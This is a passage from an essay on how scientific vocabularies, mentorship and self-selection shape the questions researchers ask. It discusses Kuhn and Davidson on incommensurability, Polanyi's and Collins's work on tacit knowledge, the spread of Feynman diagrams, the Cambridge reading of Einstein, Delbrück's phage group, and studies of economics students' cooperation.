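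Changing both laws together is harder. Kuhn argues that, in Newton's vocabulary, the statement that both laws are false is itself false, because nothing would then fix what "force" and "mass" mean. People can still change both laws, but they have to stretch the words to do it, which slightly alters their meaning. He compares this to asking whether an egg-laying animal that suckles its young is a mammal. Zoologists can decide that it is, but their decision changes what "mammal" means.

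### When the mistake is in the question

A vocabulary can also keep people from noticing that a question rests on a false assumption. Suppose you ask which of five keys opens a door. Every possible answer implies that one of them does, so if the door has no working lock and is bolted from the inside, every answer is false. But if you take it for granted that one of the keys fits, each failure makes you more confident in the remaining keys, when it should make you doubt that any of them fits. After four failures, you will be certain that the fifth key works.

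Someone with five keys knows that none of them fits once the fifth fails. Researchers seldom have a complete list of possible answers, so they can nearly always think of another to try.

Eighteenth-century chemists asked why a metal gets heavier when it burns and loses its phlogiston. A hundred grams of tin, fully burned, leave about 127 grams of ash. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, who showed in 1772 that metals generally gain weight when burned, suggested that phlogiston had been buoying the metal up. Other chemists gave phlogiston a negative weight, here minus 27 grams, or said that something heavier took its place. These chemists all assumed that phlogiston leaves the tin. Lavoisier concluded that the tin loses nothing and takes up 27 grams of the part of the air he later called oxygen.

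The British philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) held that every question arises from presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) cites an example from his *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the question "What is that thing for?", asked about a clothes line. Anyone who asks this must suppose that the thing is for something, but the question can arise even if the supposition is false or the person doesn't believe it. Chemists asked about the tin because they supposed that it lost phlogiston. It does not, so they found no true answer.

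Collingwood called a presupposition relative if it also answers some other question, since people can then check it. The claim that metals lose phlogiston was relative, because it answered the question of what burning bodies give off. An absolute presupposition answers no question, and people cannot challenge it without undermining the whole inquiry. His example is a physician's assumption that a cause is something we can produce or prevent. For the tin, the best candidate for an absolute presupposition is that a chemical reaction neither creates nor destroys weight. Without this assumption, nobody would have to ask where 27 grams came from. In his 1789 textbook, Lavoisier treated it as something chemists must assume in every experiment.

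Collingwood thought it was nonsense to ask for evidence of an absolute presupposition. Yet around 1900 the chemist Hans Landolt spent years weighing sealed vessels before and after reactions to find out whether their weight changed. Either the conservation of weight was never an absolute presupposition, or people can learn to test what they once had to assume. In both cases, people can come to investigate a question that sounded like nonsense to an earlier generation.

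In *Language, Truth, and Reason* (1982), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that many sentences become candidates for truth or falsity only once people have a style of reasoning, such as laboratory experiment or statistics, that can bear on them. He discusses the Renaissance physician Paracelsus, who recommended mercury for syphilis because he linked the metal to the planet Mercury, the planet to the marketplace, and the marketplace to syphilis, which people caught there. A modern doctor can test whether mercury works, but has no way to argue for or against this chain of signs and would not know what it would mean for the chain to be wrong.

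By this standard, both Lavoisier and his opponents could judge the claim that tin loses phlogiston as true or false, because both reasoned from experiments and weighings. Most chemists eventually agreed that it was false. Hacking's idea therefore explains much larger differences than the one between two schools of chemists.

In *The Scenes of Inquiry* (1991), the historian Nicholas Jardine called a question real for a community if its members can see what sort of considerations would help to settle it. A question can make sense without being real in this way. Chemists had known since the seventeenth century that some metals gain weight when they burn, but according to Kuhn's *Structure*, most of them saw no need to explain it. Reactions changed colour and texture, so they might change weight too, and wood gets lighter when it burns. In the eighteenth century, more chemists used balances,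 they learned to collect the gases from reactions, and Newton's theory led them to believe that more weight must mean more matter. The weight gain then became a problem they could work on.

Chemists could have asked about the ash in ordinary words a hundred years earlier. They lacked equipment and a reason to care, so vocabulary does not explain the delay. It explains more about what happened after they asked. Joseph Priestley named the gas that Lavoisier called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Anyone who used this name to report an experiment was already implying that phlogiston existed.

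### What incommensurability means

"Dephlogisticated air" is also an example of what Kuhn called incommensurability, a term that comes from geometry. A square with sides 1 metre long has a diagonal of √2 metres. No unit, however small, goes a whole number of times into both lengths, but you can still compare them as precisely as you like. Kuhn likewise meant that two theories can be compared even though no common language can fully express both.

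If you replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in Priestley's reports, many sentences stay true, including those about candles burning brightly in the gas. But you lose the claim that the air lacks phlogiston, which was the point of the name. *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) accepts that the two terms sometimes refer to the same gas, even though the oxygen theory has no equivalent for the older term.

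Kuhn's most detailed case from chemistry is water. In 1750 chemists still distinguished substances mainly by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous, and they took water to be an element that was liquid by nature. They could not coherently describe, in that vocabulary, a liquid that turned into vapour and remained the same chemical substance. From the 1780s chemists classified substances so that the same substance could be solid, liquid or gaseous, and they came to see water as a compound of two gases. They could not have made this change for water alone, because a chemistry that grouped water, ice and steam together but still treated other solids and liquids as different kinds of substance would not have worked.

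One objection is that the word "water" referred to the same stuff all along. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's causal theory of reference, people attach a word to some samples, and it then refers to everything of the same kind, whatever they believe about it. Putnam concluded that "water" referred to H₂O in 1750 just as it did in 1950. Kuhn replies that H₂O includes ice and steam, which chemists in 1750 did not count as water. Their word would have to refer to liquid H₂O, so the chemical formula alone does not settle what it referred to. He grants that the theory comes very close to working for "gold", and *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* (McDowell, 2025) finds that he endorsed parts of it in several later essays. The objection also has some force in practice, because Priestley and Lavoisier could point to the same jar of gas, whatever they called it.

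In a 1983 paper that Sankey quotes, Kuhn says that problems of translation arise "only for a small subgroup of (usually interdefined) terms". These few terms can still have a large effect on which questions scientists can ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after someone had introduced a particular theory. Those statements are nonsense in the older vocabulary, so nobody using it could have asked whether they were true.

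### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could make sense of the idea that people have radically different systems of concepts. His best-known argument, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson's attack on the idea, goes roughly like this:

1. A conceptual scheme, the set of concepts through which people understand the world, goes with a language. Two groups have different schemes only if they cannot translate each other's language.
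2. Anyone who claims that another group's scheme differs from ours has to say how it differs.
3. They have to say this in our language. Davidson calls Kuhn "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and Kuhn does it in modern English.
4. If our language can express the difference, it can express the other scheme. So translation has not failed, and the scheme is not closed to us.

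Davidson argues that if nobody could describe an alien scheme, we would have no reason to think we had found a language at all. To recognise noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly do this in any detail without interpreting the words. Defining an alien scheme as one that is mostly true but untranslatable does not help, because understanding what it is for a sentence in another language to be true already involves translation. We understand this for a German sentence by knowing, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

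Davidson also considers partial failures of translation, which are closer to what Kuhn described. A ketch and a yawl are both two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Suppose your friend sees a ketch go by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" differently from you. If they have good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that they use the word differently. You can conclude this only by assuming that your friend is right about most things, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Davidson thinks that we always need this assumption, and that evidence never requires us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts instead of different beliefs. You could say that Priestley had a false belief about oxygen, or that he had a different concept.

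### Kuhn's reply

Kuhn answered that understanding a language is different from being able to translate it. Historians who start with an unintelligible text can learn its language, but he said it was an open question whether they could then translate it. Children learn a first language with nothing to translate it into. Bilingual people can understand a sentence in one language and find no good equivalent in the other. Sankey adds that if people had to translate a language before they could understand it, nobody could have made the first translation.

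Sankey also finds a gap in the third step of Davidson's argument. By "our language" Davidson means the whole of English, whereas Kuhn was writing about small technical vocabularies within it. A historian can explain in English what medieval physicists meant by "impetus" and also show that the term cannot be defined in the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics. This is consistent because the explanation can use all of English, not just the Newtonian vocabulary. Sankey therefore calls the argument sound but limited. It refutes people who claim that English cannot express an idea and then express that idea in English, but Kuhn did not make that claim.

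A defender of Davidson could say that English gained a concept once the historian explained impetus, so nothing is closed to English speakers. Kuhn agrees that people can add old terms to their language, but says they must keep those terms separate from the ones they use to describe the world. A chemist can talk about dephlogisticated air in a history seminar, but would cause confusion by writing the term on a laboratory cylinder.

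Davidson and Kuhn end up fairly close. Davidson allows that we can make sense of failures of translation "when they are local enough", because we understand so much else, and by 1983 Kuhn was claiming only local failures. They still disagree about whether such cases show a difference in concepts. People who want to know why a group never asked a certain question usually don't need to settle this, since a false belief that everyone shares can keep a question from being asked just as well as a missing concept can.

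### What is left of the strong version

In his reply to Davidson, Kuhn gives up the strong version's claim that researchers cannot grasp alternatives. He says that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything that can be said in another. Learning the second language does not require forgetting the first.

But people will make this effort only if they suspect there is something to learn. Kuhn found that when historians come across a passage that makes no sense, they usually put it down to error, ignorance or superstition. Some misreadings are harder to catch because most of the text seems clear. When Max Planck wrote of "the energy element *hν*" before 1907, he meant a convenient way of dividing up energy that he took to be continuous. Modern physicists use nearly the same words for an indivisible quantum, so they can read much of early Planck without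 realising that he meant something else. This supports the middle version, that people are mostly unaware of what their training has given them.

Patton thinks incommensurability in the early Kuhn is mainly a practical problem of this kind. She imagines a scientist who has learned that a battery must contain a liquid. The scientist needs a battery, looks past a stack of dry cells in the corner and says there are none in the room. A colleague could correct the mistake by connecting one of the cells to a lamp, though the scientist would have to change some working habits to use it.

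Two scientists can understand a pair of competing theories perfectly and still reasonably prefer different ones. One reason is *methodological incommensurability*, which philosophers distinguish from failures of translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as the lack of fixed rules for weighing values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope against one another. Patton notes in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* that Kuhn admitted some holdouts may never accept a new theory. They may still have judged it fairly, understanding it but giving more weight to what it failed to explain.

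Vocabulary can still bias the judgement if the evidence can be described only in one side's terms. Lavoisier and his opponents avoided this problem because they could all say that the ash weighed 27 grams more than the tin, which did not require believing in phlogiston or oxygen. Rivals without such neutral descriptions will find it harder to judge each other fairly, though neither Kuhn's argument nor Davidson's shows that it is impossible.

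## What students take from a mentor without being told

Students also learn by working alongside a practicing researcher. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), the physical chemist and philosopher from whom Kuhn borrowed the term "tacit knowledge", thought that students pick up rules this way that their teachers could not state. If he was right, they may pick up assumptions about what a problem is in the same way, without teacher or student noticing.

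### Polanyi's apprentice

"To learn by example is to submit to authority", Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage that Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces. He argued that apprentices follow a master because they trust the master's way of doing things, even though they cannot explain in detail why it works. By watching and imitating, they unconsciously pick up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not know. Polanyi thought that people could learn these hidden rules only if they were willing to imitate uncritically.

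One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists who start to tip steer toward the side they are falling to, and the turn holds them up. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the turn that balances the bicycle has a radius of v²/(g tan θ), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At a lean of 6 degrees, the radius is about 24 metres at 5 metres per second and 6 metres at half that speed. Few cyclists know this rule, even among those who teach children to ride, and knowing it would not keep a beginner upright.

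Apprentices who can't tell which of the master's habits matter have to copy all of them. A student who watches a supervisor choose a problem may hear the supervisor's reasons, but not about alternatives the supervisor never thought of. If the work then goes well, the student has grounds for trusting the whole approach, including any parts that contributed nothing. An unexamined assumption can therefore survive for a long time if it does no obvious harm.

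Kuhn cited Polanyi on apprenticeship, but *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* (Nye, 2016) reports that Kuhn thought Polanyi put too much emphasis on the individual scientist. The sociologist Harry Collins later came to a similar view. Taber, reviewing Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, says that Collins places an important kind of tacit knowledge in society rather than in any one person. If so, students who change supervisors within the same group may notice little difference.

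### Seven laboratories and a laser

Collins (1974) began with a case in which it was easy to tell whether someone had learned the skill. In *The TEA Set*, he studied how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A gas laser gives more power at higher pressure, but electricity then tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser rather than along it. It kept the device secret until announcing it in early 1970.

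In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one of these lasers or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five to universities. He found them by asking each one for the names of others. To check his list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no more.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried and about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing every quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links between British and North American laboratories, four of which involved someone moving for a long period. Two people told him about failed attempts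 to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Many of these links depended on people already knowing each other. A Scottish university got its information from Americans who had done their doctorates in the same group, under the same supervisor, eight or ten years earlier. Most of the other British laboratories relied on a government defence laboratory that was so far ahead that they posed no competitive threat to it.

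In a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what a visitor could learn. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires are, so anyone working from one would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. But the wire from there to the top electrode is too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, stops the laser from working. A visitor would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame.

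Visitors could also pick up false beliefs. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to do this and failed. Collins estimates that it could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its peers. Another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. The source laboratory had passed on a false assumption about what the problem required along with a real skill, much as Polanyi's account would lead us to expect.

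The builders did not fully understand why their own lasers worked, either. A member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought was insignificant. Anyone who learned by copying that group's equipment would have used the right transformer without knowing why it mattered.

Some of what the articles left out could have been written down, though. The physicists were competing, and one admitted that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another said an article contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Collins later studied attempts to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he still stresses personal contact, but suggests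 that adding a little information to experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce.

The laser study is mainly evidence about skills. All seven laboratories wanted the same device and agreed on what would count as success, and a working laser made with banister rail disproved a mistaken belief about electrodes. Collins says that he makes no claim about the physicists' paradigm, and that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

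### How Feynman diagrams spread

Theorists work on paper, so one might expect their methods to spread more easily in print. The historian David Kaiser examined this in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) by following one of their tools, the Feynman diagram, from person to person.

Richard Feynman invented his diagrams to keep track of long calculations about electrons and light. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and to calculate how likely they are to scatter, physicists add up all the ways this can happen. In a diagram, straight lines stand for electrons, wavy lines for photons, and every point where they meet contributes a factor of e, the electron's charge. Exchanging one photon takes two points, which gives e², or about 1/137 in suitable units. Exchanging two photons takes four, which gives e⁴, or about 1/19,000. Each extra photon contributes much less, so physicists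 can stop after the first few. The diagrams also help them avoid leaving anything out, since two electrons can exchange two photons in nine different ways and each has its own diagram.

Feynman presented the diagrams to a private meeting of leading theorists in the spring of 1948, and nobody seemed able to follow him. His younger colleague Freeman Dyson did much more to spread them. Dyson had spent long periods talking with both Feynman and Julian Schwinger, whose rival method used no diagrams. In two articles published in 1949, Dyson showed that the methods were equivalent and gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into equations.

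Anyone with a library could now read the instructions, but most users learned in person. Dyson had moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the autumn of 1948, with eleven other young theorists. Their offices were unfinished, so they spent much of it around desks in a single room, where Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams. They then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The Princeton group and the people they trained wrote more than four-fifths of these articles, and all but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman.

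The users were also young. According to Kaiser's lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), 37 percent of first-time users were graduate students and 45 percent were postdoctoral researchers. No textbook on the diagrams came out until 1955. One of Dyson's first pupils, Fritz Rohrlich, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach him the method.

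These figures show that contact mattered, but not what it provided. A mentor can correct a student's mistakes, persuade them that a method is worth the trouble, or suggest a problem to try it on. In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), Kaiser discusses an objection by Stephen Turner, who asks how historians could show that truly tacit knowledge caused anything. Kaiser still uses the term "tacit knowledge" to describe how the diagrams spread, but he doesn't claim that nobody could have put that knowledge into words.

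He also describes an exception from the early Cold War, when a small group of Soviet physicists learned to use the diagrams from articles alone, with no personal contact that he could find. They became competent at one kind of calculation but did not pick up the more improvised uses common among physicists who knew one another. Most of their Soviet colleagues took up the diagrams only after face-to-face meetings with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s. So readers could learn the rules from print, but apparently could not get a sense of what else they could do with the diagrams.

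### What the diagrams were for

Physicists who learned Feynman diagrams from different people soon drew them differently. Students at Cornell drew diagrams that looked more like their teachers' than like those drawn at Columbia, Rochester or Chicago. Kaiser says that with practice you can look at the diagrams physicists drew, and the calculations they used them for, and guess where they trained.

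Some of these differences were only matters of style, but others were differences in framing, because physicists who had all learned to draw the diagrams disagreed about what they meant. Some treated them as pictures of what particles do, and others saw them only as a way to remember long mathematical expressions. Norman Kroll's students at Columbia stayed close to Dyson's rules, while Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley largely rejected them and tried to build a new theory from the diagrams to replace the one from which Dyson had derived them.

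Physicists' work on nuclear particles shows how strongly they had come to rely on Feynman diagrams. The forces between these particles are so strong that the factor corresponding to e² in electron calculations is between 7 and 57. If it is 10, one exchange contributes a factor of 10, two contribute 100 and three contribute 1,000, so the terms that physicists would normally ignore become the largest. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Yet more than half of the articles with diagrams in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954 were about nuclear topics. Fewer than 20 percent used the diagrams for the long electron calculations that Feynman and Dyson had designed them for.

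Training is part of Kaiser's explanation. Teachers often set homework in which students only had to draw the right diagrams for a problem, so students learned to start with the diagrams. The habit was also useful, because physicists could use the diagrams to sort out which of the many newly discovered particles took part in which reactions, even when they could not calculate the results. In 1973 three physicists discovered a property of the strong nuclear force that made some of these calculations legitimate.

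### How Cambridge read Einstein

The historian Andrew Warwick's *Masters of Theory* (2003) describes a clearer case of people who mastered the same equations as someone else but thought the equations answered a different question. The book is about mathematical physics at Cambridge, where undergraduates spent years practising difficult problems for a fiercely competitive examination. According to the University of Chicago Press's description of the book, Warwick argues that the skills they learned profoundly shaped how they received new work, including Einstein's theory of relativity.

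Around 1900, the leading Cambridge theorist was Joseph Larmor, who thought that matter consisted of electrons and that electrons were structures in the ether. His students therefore wanted to know what happens to matter when it moves through the ether, and why nobody could detect this motion. Larmor's answer used what physicists now call the Lorentz transformation:

x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

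Here x and t are position and time measured in the ether, v is an object's speed through it and c is the speed of light. When written with x′ and t′, the electrical equations for a moving object look just like those for an object at rest. Larmor concluded that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, which hides the motion from anyone travelling with them. At the Earth's speed around the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, a metre rod would shrink by 5 billionths of a metre.

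Einstein's 1905 paper contained the same transformation, but he derived it from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed, and the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. He treated the transformation as a result about how people measure space and time, and he called the ether superfluous.

Ebenezer Cunningham, who had come top in the Cambridge examination in 1902, was one of the first British theorists to use Einstein's paper. He used it in a 1907 article on the mass of a moving electron, a problem in Larmor's field. In his book *Aether and Matter* (1900), Larmor had proved the transformation only to second order, keeping terms the size of v²/c² (about one part in 100 million for the Earth) and ignoring smaller ones. Cunningham noted that Larmor had since told him it was exact and said he had known this for some time. Einstein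 had also derived it exactly. To someone with this training, Einstein's paper looked like a contribution to the theory of electrons, and Cunningham could use it without giving up the ether.

Einstein started from hypotheses about space and time, which he considered fundamental. According to *The Cantabrigian tales*, a Times Higher Education review of Warwick's book, this made no sense to theorists in Cambridge, because they expected the properties of space and time to emerge from their own theories. Physics Today's review, *Masters of Theory*, adds that they disliked his denial of the ether for reasons other than conservatism. Einstein's paper gave them a reason to doubt that the ether existed, but they could also read it as an answer to their question about how matter moves through the ether.

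Their view was understandable, since Einstein's theory and an exact version of Larmor's used the same transformation, and no experiment at the time could distinguish them. Their training also helped them find new results. Cambridge students learned to solve problems in electricity by inversion, which moves a point at distance r from the centre of a sphere of radius K to a distance of K²/r, so with a radius of 2, a point 4 units away moves to 1 unit away. According to Wikipedia's *Ebenezer Cunningham*, Cunningham and Harry Bateman extended this method to four dimensions and showed that Maxwell's equations keep their form under it. This gave them a wider family of transformations than the one in Einstein's paper.

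Warwick also compared Cunningham with Norman Campbell, who had trained as an experimenter at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Campbell argued in 1910 that relativity gave physicists reason to abandon the ether. Both men worked in the same university and read the same theory, which suggests that their training led them to different conclusions. But the comparison involves only two people, who may also have differed in temperament.

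Cunningham's case is better evidence about framings than the laser study. He had all the mathematical skill he needed and learned the theory from print, but he placed it among problems he already had. But much of his framing came from years of solving examination problems, as well as from Larmor, so the case shows more about a whole system of training than about a single mentor.

It also counts against the strong version of the thesis, that people cannot grasp or fairly judge alternatives while they hold a framing. In BBC Science Focus' *How British scientists inspired and ensured Einstein's place in history*, Warwick says that responses to Einstein's work in Cambridge varied between 1905 and 1920, and that people ignored it at first. But Arthur Eddington, who came top in the same examination two years after Cunningham, became the best-known British advocate of Einstein's general theory.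 The training seems to have delayed a different reading of Einstein's work but not prevented it.

### Delbrück and the phage group

A mentor can also shape a field by choosing what everyone in it studies. Max Delbrück, a German physicist turned biologist who came to the United States in 1937, studied phages (viruses that infect bacteria) to understand how genes copy themselves. A single phage can produce about 200 more inside a bacterium in half an hour. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the group that formed around Delbrück to study how a few researchers can grow into a discipline.

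The Phage Group began with Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey, who were in contact by 1943, according to *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' 1993 memoir of Delbrück. Delbrück joked that they were two enemy aliens and "another misfit in society". Most phage researchers then used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could not easily compare results. According to another chapter of the memoir, *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, he negotiated a "phage treaty" in 1944, in which the researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*.

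The following year, Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, because he wanted biologists to think quantitatively. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 students. About 130 people took one of the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, although some may have come because they already shared Delbrück's interests. His first phage meeting, in 1947, drew only eight people. In June 1953, according to Cobb (2013), 272 scientists attended a symposium on viruses at Cold Spring Harbor.

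Members of the phage group joked that they belonged to a "Phage Church", with Cold Spring Harbor as its Mecca and Max Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech as its Vatican. James Watson, who first spent a summer at Cold Spring Harbor in 1948 as Luria's student, recalled that there "my approach to science as well as to people became indelibly fixed". Another member, Gunther Stent, said that people in the field had come to ask, "What will Max think of it?" These are fond memories from people who did well, so they are better evidence of how members felt about the group than of how it affected their research.

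The treaty made results comparable by focusing work on seven phages, all of which kill the bacteria they infect. Some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations before becoming active, a condition called lysogeny. Researchers who worked only on the seven could not observe this important phenomenon, and Delbrück doubted that it existed. Around 1950, André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute in Paris used a different bacterium to show that lysogeny exists. He had met the phage group in 1946 and liked its approach, but he came from a laboratory where earlier researchers had taken lysogeny seriously. Delbrück's group accepted lysogeny once Lwoff had good evidence, and several of its members went to work at the Pasteur Institute.

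Mullins later turned his work on the phage group into a general account of how scientific groups develop. As Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises it, a cluster of researchers at one institution disperses as its students become successful in their own right. Most groups never get this far, and those that do need a coherent research programme as well as a leader. Delbrück's later career supports this. In the 1950s he turned to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows toward light, and from 1965 he organised eight long summer workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor. The workshops attracted more than 100 people, but the fungus never became nearly as important to biology as phages had been.

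Money mattered too. Creager's *The paradox of the phage group* (2010) points out that health charities supported phage research because people feared disease. The Caltech project that Delbrück joined in 1938 was meant to help explain the role of viruses in cancer. With less funding, molecular biology would probably have grown more slowly, even if its founders had been just as inspiring.

### Learning from print and breaking with teachers

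Some researchers learned more than technical instructions from papers and books. The microscopist Thomas Anderson remembered three of Delbrück's early papers sixteen years after reading them. He admired the design of the experiments and the style of the reports, calling the papers "a little green island of logic" in a muddled field. Watson became interested in Delbrück through *What Is Life?*, a popular book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Readers can pick up a sense of what good work looks like before they meet anyone who does it, though both men later spent time with the phage group.

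Students can also reject what their teachers believe. The historian Jed Buchwald (2016), in *Thomas Kuhn*, describes how Heinrich Hertz trained under Hermann von Helmholtz in Berlin in the late 1870s. Hertz absorbed Helmholtz's approach to electricity so thoroughly that he solved a problem on which Helmholtz had stumbled. When Hertz later produced electric waves in air, he at first thought they fitted Helmholtz's theory, but he eventually decided they did not and worked out a new account based on Maxwell's equations.

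Yet Hertz did not become a Maxwellian in the British sense. British physicists treated electric charge as a feature of the field, and he continued to think about charge in a way they could not accept. He had given up his teacher's theory but kept part of the framing behind it. We might expect this if students can examine a theory more easily than the assumptions they learned with it.

Buchwald is an example himself, since he studied under Kuhn at Princeton. In *Structure*, Kuhn had written that the wave theory of light first appeared during the early stages of a crisis in optics. Buchwald went through the same history and found no crisis when Thomas Young proposed the theory. But he used Kuhn's method of working through the problems that past scientists had solved and looking for assumptions they never stated. He says he learned this mostly from Kuhn's example and not from *Structure*.

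A historian can always find something that a student kept, so such cases alone are weak evidence for Polanyi. Hertz and Buchwald would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted which of their teachers' assumptions they would keep.

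## Whether training produces shared framings or selects people who already have them

Students usually have some choice about who trains them, and mentors choose among the students who apply. If both prefer people they already agree with, a group can come to share a framing that none of its members learned there. Suppose 100 students enter a field with two rival approaches, each taught by one mentor. Fifty students lean toward each approach, and 80 percent of each group pick the mentor they lean toward. Each mentor then has 50 students, 40 of whom already agreed with the mentor's approach. If the other ten get discouraged and leave, the agreement among those who remain looks like the result of thorough training, even though none of them changed their mind.

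Fleck and Kuhn did not separate training from selection. Both described what trained scientists have in common without finding out what they had thought before their training. Historical cases of apprenticeship, such as Delbrück's summer course, have the same weakness.

A good test measures people's views before and after the training. It also needs a comparison group, because students change during their early twenties whatever they study. Entry to the training should not depend on the views in question, which is easiest to ensure by admitting people by lottery. Economics is the best-tested case. Its introductory courses often treat people as self-interested, and critics have long suspected that students learn to behave that way.

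### Do economics students learn to be selfish?

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing, so defecting paid more whatever the other player did. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60 percent of the time and other students 39 percent. Sex, year of study and the version of the game explained some of this gap, but about 17 percentage points remained. When players could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, economics majors defected 29 percent of the time and other students 26 percent, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

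The players' explanations are more relevant to framing than their choices are. Among the economics students, 31 percent referred only to features of the game, compared with 17 percent of the others, who more often mentioned their partner or human nature. Frank and colleagues also describe a 1981 experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, who asked people what a fair contribution to a common fund would be. More than a third of the economics graduate students refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify. They may not have seen fairness as part of the problem, though Marwell and Ames compared them with much younger students.

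These differences could all have existed before anyone took an economics course. To test for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared students in different years, using the games without promises. Outside economics, the defection rate was 54 percent among younger students and 40 percent among older ones. Among economics majors, it was hardly lower for older students (70 percent against 74). If this reflects training, economics kept its students from becoming more cooperative, as other students did, rather than making them more selfish. But the older and younger students were different people, and some of the less committed may have left economics before the later years.

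Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students in both September and December. They asked, for example, how likely the students would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. More students moved toward less honest answers in a microeconomics class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma than in one whose teacher specialised in the development of Maoist China. The shift was smallest in an astronomy class. This test compared changes over the term between classes, but the students had chosen their classes and were only predicting what they would do.

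Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, left envelopes of money in classrooms. The returns suggested that economics students were more honest than the others, although nobody could tell who had picked up each envelope. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) replied in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*. They conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous, but still argued that economics training encourages people to expect self-interest from others, and that people who expect a partner to defect nearly always defect too.

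### Donations in Zurich and a lottery in Sweden

At the University of Zurich, students renewing their registration each semester could tick boxes to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, or both. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, examined 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students. About 62 percent of economics and business students gave to at least one fund, compared with 69 percent of other students. But most of the gap already existed when new students made their first decision, before they had heard any lectures (68 percent against 73).

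Business students accounted for nearly all of the difference in giving. During their first two years, students who later specialised in economics proper gave more often than average (73 percent), and those who later chose business gave less often (61 percent). Frey and Meier also tracked individual students over time and found that an extra semester of economics made no detectable difference. This analysis could use only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once, so it would miss any change in the views of students who ticked the same boxes every semester out of habit.

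The Zurich data show that sorting happens early, but not what causes it. The subject's public image may be one cause. *Did you know that Economics is not only about money?* (2026) reports that high school students who were more altruistic became more interested in studying economics after a short talk on what economists do. The students stated this interest right after the talk, so it may not have lasted. Still, the result suggests that the popular accounts Fleck saw as the first stage of initiation also affect who enters the field.

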